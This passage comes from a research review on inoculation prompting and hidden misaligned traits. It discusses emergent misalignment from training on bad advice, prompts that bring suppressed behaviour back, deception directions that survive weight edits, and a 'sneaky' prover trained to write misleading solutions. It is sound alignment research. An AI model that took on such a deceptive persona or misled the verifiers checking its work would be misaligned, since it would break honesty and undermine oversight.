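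A prover also trains on solutions it writes itself, so the lower figure is the better guide. But training on a model's own lies was an unreliable protection, helping DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably and Qwen3-32B hardly at all. The experiment also trained the models by imitation, not with rewards.

Ordinary inoculation prompting includes no good examples without the prompt, whereas a prover is constantly trained on such examples in its helpful role. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding them. In one of its six experiments, the training answers were in French, which the researchers wanted, and mostly in capital letters, which they didn't. They kept the request for capitals on most examples but paired a small set of clean examples with various ordinary prompts. Compared with inoculating every example, this reduced the unwanted behaviour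 under ordinary prompts in all six experiments. It also lowered emergent misalignment in all three that used harmful advice.

Two further findings are directly relevant to a prover. Leakage increased substantially when bad answers appeared under the ordinary prompts, but changed little when good answers appeared under the inoculation prompt. Using many different ordinary prompts for the clean examples also reduced leakage more than using a single one. Dymkiewicz and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results don't show what happened to the internal representation of the unwanted trait.

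### What the activations show with and without the prompt

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, examined the internals of inoculated models to find out why some prompts revive the bad behaviour. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on five sets of bad advice, using the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. In the smaller model, misalignment averaged 1.2% with no system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt.

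They then tried many other system prompts and measured how close each one brought the model to its state during training:

$$a(t)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\cos\big(h(q,t),\,\mu_{\text{train}}\big)$$

Here $h(q,t)$ is the activation at the last token before the reply, for question $q$ under system prompt $t$. The vector $\mu_{\text{train}}$ is the average activation at that position over the training examples, and $Q$ is a set of questions separate from the ones used to measure behaviour.

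Prompts with a higher $a(t)$ revived more misalignment, with rank correlations of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. Text similarity, which a separate text model judged from the prompts' wording and meaning, had weaker correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. The difference was much greater for a harmless trait, answering in capital letters. Closeness in activations had correlations of 0.90 and 0.92 with the return of the capitals, while text similarity had slightly negative ones.

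This is some of the most direct evidence that a prompt can control access to a trait that remains in the weights, although it is still a correlation. $\mu_{\text{train}}$ includes everything the training prompt does to the activations, rather than isolating a persona, so Kwon and colleagues can't say whether a character, the wording of the instruction or something else makes a prompt effective.

Attempts to edit the trait out also suggest that it can persist without showing in the model's behavior. Nadaf changed a model's weights to remove the persona subspace, but adding the subspace back to the activations restored the misalignment at the same strength as before the edit. In one further test, an inoculation-style prompt also made misaligned answers more likely again. An experimenter who removes a deception direction from a prover's weights should therefore test both role prompts, and several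 similar ones, before concluding that the direction is gone.

### What this predicts for a prover

No one has tested these findings on a prover, so the predictions here are inferences from models trained in other ways.

The model should give misleading solutions mostly under the sneaky prompt. About half the time, training rewards correct solutions under the helpful prompt, which resembles both the balanced data that Su and colleagues used and the clean examples that reduced leakage for Dymkiewicz and colleagues. Any leakage should be most likely on mathematics problems under unfamiliar prompts, because these resemble the sneaky role's training but lack the helpful prompt that training linked to correct answers. A test with general questions about power or money could easily miss it.

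The helpful role could still learn some misleading behaviour of its own, because Kirchner and colleagues' practical reward gives it some incentive to produce persuasive wrong solutions. Reinforcing these would resemble placing bad answers under ordinary prompts, the error that most clearly increased leakage in Dymkiewicz and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is imperfect because most of the helpful role's wrong solutions are probably honest mistakes, while the misplaced answers openly displayed the unwanted trait.

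The model most likely has a sneaky character in its shared weights that becomes active mainly under the sneaky prompt. A persona direction could then be strongly active in the sneaky role and nearly inactive in the helpful one, even if the two roles share a representation of deception. Only cases where the helpful role knowingly lies can show whether the representation is shared or separate.

Kwon and colleagues' measure could be used to study those lies. An experimenter could write twenty or more versions of the helpful prompt, each giving the prover a different reason to endorse a wrong answer, such as a faulty answer key. For each version, they would measure how often the prover knowingly gives the wrong answer and the cosine similarity between its activations before the solution and its average activations in the sneaky role. They would first subtract the average activation over all the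 prompts, so that features common to every mathematics problem don't dominate the cosine.

If the helpful prover lies more often when its internal state is closer to the sneaky state, that would suggest it lies by taking on the sneaky role, as in the persona-direction test described earlier. Even without such a link, the two roles could share a lie signal later in the solution. Running the same prompts through the prover's original weights would show whether any link came from prover–verifier training.
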